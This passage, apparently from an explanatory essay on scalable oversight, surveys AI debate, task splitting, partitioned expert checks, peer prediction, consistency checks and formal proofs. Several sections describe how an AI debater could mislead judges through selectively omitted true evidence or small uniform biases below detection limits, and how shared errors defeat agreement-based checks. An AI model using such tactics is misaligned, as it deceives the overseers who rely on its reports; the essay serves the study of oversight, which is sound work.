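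Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary slanted arguments may have less effect. However, a model trained to win debates would also keep the arguments that sway judges. Participants who identified the slanted side chose it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%), but only 30% identified it. Judges were more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but the study used only four stories, so the difference could come from the stories themselves.

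A debater may be able to mislead a judge without fallacies or jargon. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly argues that it is, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It could show photographs of rust and leave out equally accurate evidence of a design fault. The judge would then reach the right verdict about safety but get a one-sided view of who was to blame.

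Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of debate in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any that is more than a set distance from the truth. If that limit is four percentage points, a debater can shift every report by one point in the same direction and still win the debate. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information in the shifts grows with the number of reports and the square of the shift.

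Holland and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on averaging, which reduces noise but not bias. If the opponent can also challenge the average error over the last N reports, the limit for that average can be √N times smaller than the limit for a single report. Over 100 reports, it falls from 4 points to 0.4, which exposes the one-point shift. Smaller shifts can still go undetected, and the judge has more work. The check also compares the reports with human judgment or another outside source, so it can't reveal a bias in that source. Their analysis is theoretical, and they do not show that existing AI systems behave this way.

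### Splitting the work into parts

Another approach is to divide a task into parts that people can check. If an AI system writes a report on whether a new drug is worth its price, a clerk can check the arithmetic and references, and experts can spend their time on the assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on splitting a question into parts for safety assessments. The first is that some parts still need judgment. Researchers sometimes build a deliberately flawed model to study how AI systems misbehave, and someone then has to decide how far the results apply to the next real system. Experts may disagree about that no matter how finely they divide the rest of the work. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether that is true of alignment research.

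Their other objection is that the parts are hard to recombine when their errors are related. Suppose a safety assessment is valid only if all ten of its parts are right, and each part has a 95% chance of being right. If the parts fail independently, the assessment has about a 60% chance of being valid (0.95¹⁰). If they all depend on one theory and can only fail together, the chance is 95%. If no two can fail at once, it is 50%.

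Wrongly assuming that the parts are independent may make someone too pessimistic here, although it made people too optimistic in the earlier example of ten studies that all supported the same conclusion. Checking each part correctly is therefore not enough to know which way the overall assessment will be wrong.

One way to limit the problem is to have an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Developers could score the agent by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies. This score would reward the agent for preserving what the research found, including any mistake that runs through all of it.

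### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes many experts can recognise a wrong answer even though none of them can find the right one. A cardiologist may not know what is making a patient ill but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

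Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, each belonging to a different specialty. For each case, the researchers pick one diagnosis at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is right. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the answer. If the specialist says no, the researchers know only that that diagnosis is wrong, and they check whether the AI system chose it.

Among the cases where the specialist said no, suppose the system is right 70% of the time. Its right answers always survive the check. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong diagnoses, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so its answer survives two times in three. The share of answers that survive is

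70% + 30% × ⅔ = 90%

The researchers see the 90% and work backwards. If there are K possible answers and a share q of the system's answers survive, then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Someone who took the 90% at face value would overrate the system by 20 points.

Using such weak evidence makes the estimate noisier. To match the precision of an estimate based on known answers, researchers need 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many cases, where A is the system's accuracy. That is about four times as many in this example, but 71 times for a system that is right 20% of the time with 16 possible answers.

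Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing sets of questions. For one model's answers to American medical exam questions, the formula's average estimate of accuracy was 92.7%, the same as the figure from the full answer key. It did much worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports that a model had to sort into 16 industries, where it estimated 11% accuracy, with a standard error of about 16 points, compared with 19% from the known answers. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well the method works with real experts.

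The formula multiplies any bias in the specialists' answers. If they rule out the right answer often enough to lower the share of answers that survive by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy falls by three points with four options and by 15 points with sixteen. The method also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one, and a ten-year strategy has no such list.

### Scoring judges against one another

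When nobody can provide even part of the answer, an organiser can still compare judges' reports. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which rewards a judge whose report helps predict what another judge will say.

Suppose reviewers find a serious flaw in 30% of AI-written reports. When one reviewer finds a flaw, a second reviewer of the same report finds one 60% of the time. When the first finds none, the second finds one 17% of the time. An organiser who knows these rates can treat the first reviewer's report as a forecast of the second's, either 60% or 17%, and give it a Brier score (lower is better). If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who has found a flaw can expect these scores:

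- for reporting it, 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- for keeping quiet, 0.6 × 0.83² + 0.4 × 0.17² = 0.42

A reviewer who has found a flaw therefore gains by reporting it, even though the organiser never finds out whether the flaw is real. By the same calculation, a reviewer who has found nothing does best by saying so.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, does not require the organiser to know such rates. Judges give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of reviewers report a flaw when the average prediction was 20%, those reviewers score well even though most of their colleagues disagree. The idea is that people who have noticed something expect others to notice it too, while people who haven't noticed it underestimate how many will.

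In reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, forecasters try to predict the median forecast of another skilled group. An organiser can use it for questions that nobody can ever settle, such as what would have happened under a rejected strategy. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their own best estimate of the truth is usually a good guess at that group's forecast.

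None of these schemes can separate shared insights from shared errors. If every reviewer approves reports with a confident summary, a new reviewer can predict the others perfectly by reading only the summary. A reviewer who finds a flaw that the others always miss would score worse for reporting it. For example, nearly all the scientists who predicted the results of Tierney and colleagues' hiring experiment made the same mistake. Under reciprocal scoring, a scientist who predicted the true result would have scored badly because it was far from the others' typical forecast.

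Developers also use agreement to train AI models. Yang and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for being certain, or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts at the problem. This can teach a model to avoid careless mistakes, because these vary from one attempt to the next. But if a misunderstanding leads most attempts to the same wrong answer, the reward will reinforce that answer.

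Larger panels of AI judges often share errors too. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues used panels of seven, giving four members either a true or a false belief and the other three the opposite one. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussing the debate lowered their accuracy from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. Panels of different models with different personas improved from 58% to 64% after discussion.

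The two kinds of panel also differed in who changed their minds. In panels of copies, minority members given a true belief abandoned the right answer 17% of the time, while those given a false belief switched to the right answer only 9% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11% and 28%. Diversity therefore seems to help, although Carro and colleagues can't tell whether the different models or the different personas were responsible.

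### Consistency checks

Comparing a judge's answers with one another can also reveal errors without anyone knowing the outcome. Suppose an AI system gives a 70% chance that a project will finish on time and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will not. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one must be off by ten percentage points or more. The experiment in which officials' probabilities for two opposing claims added up to 110% used the same logic.

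Consistency checks work even on systems that outperform every human. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that a chess engine gave opposing assessments of positions that were equivalent under the rules. They also found an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. A person can recognise both as mistakes without knowing the best chess move or the right bail decision.

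Passing the check proves much less. If the system had given the project a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of missing the deadline, its answers would be consistent, but the true chance of finishing on time could still be 10%. A reviewer who adds two points to every report's score will rank the reports consistently but overrate them all. Such biases are especially likely to survive the check because they affect every answer in the same way. Training a model to be consistent could make matters worse by teaching it to repeat the same mistake everywhere, which would remove the contradictions that would have exposed it.

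### Turning judgment into proof

In some fields, an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can check that each step follows from the ones before. Checking a long proof requires no more insight than checking a short one, and a persuasive style does not affect the result.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a machine-checked proof, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI system's reasoning or wait for experts to agree about it. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. It said that any method of solving 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the number of values, and researchers had relied on it for years to argue that other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow describes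 the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), along with the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

People still have to judge whether the computer checked the statement that matters. The refutation concerns how running time grows as problems get very large, which does not by itself mean anyone can solve the problems companies face today any faster. Formal statements can also contain mistakes. Suppose a developer wants proof that a payment program never charges a customer twice, but the formal statement covers only payments made on the same day. The computer will accept a correct proof of that statement, even though the program may still charge a customer again the next day.

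Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, so reviewers can give it much more attention. But they must first be able to write the statement. Liu and colleagues point out that judging scientific explanations and new hypotheses often takes more than checking a final answer. A developer who wants proof that an AI system has no hidden goal would first have to define "hidden goal" precisely enough for a computer to check, then decide whether the definition covers everything people worry about.
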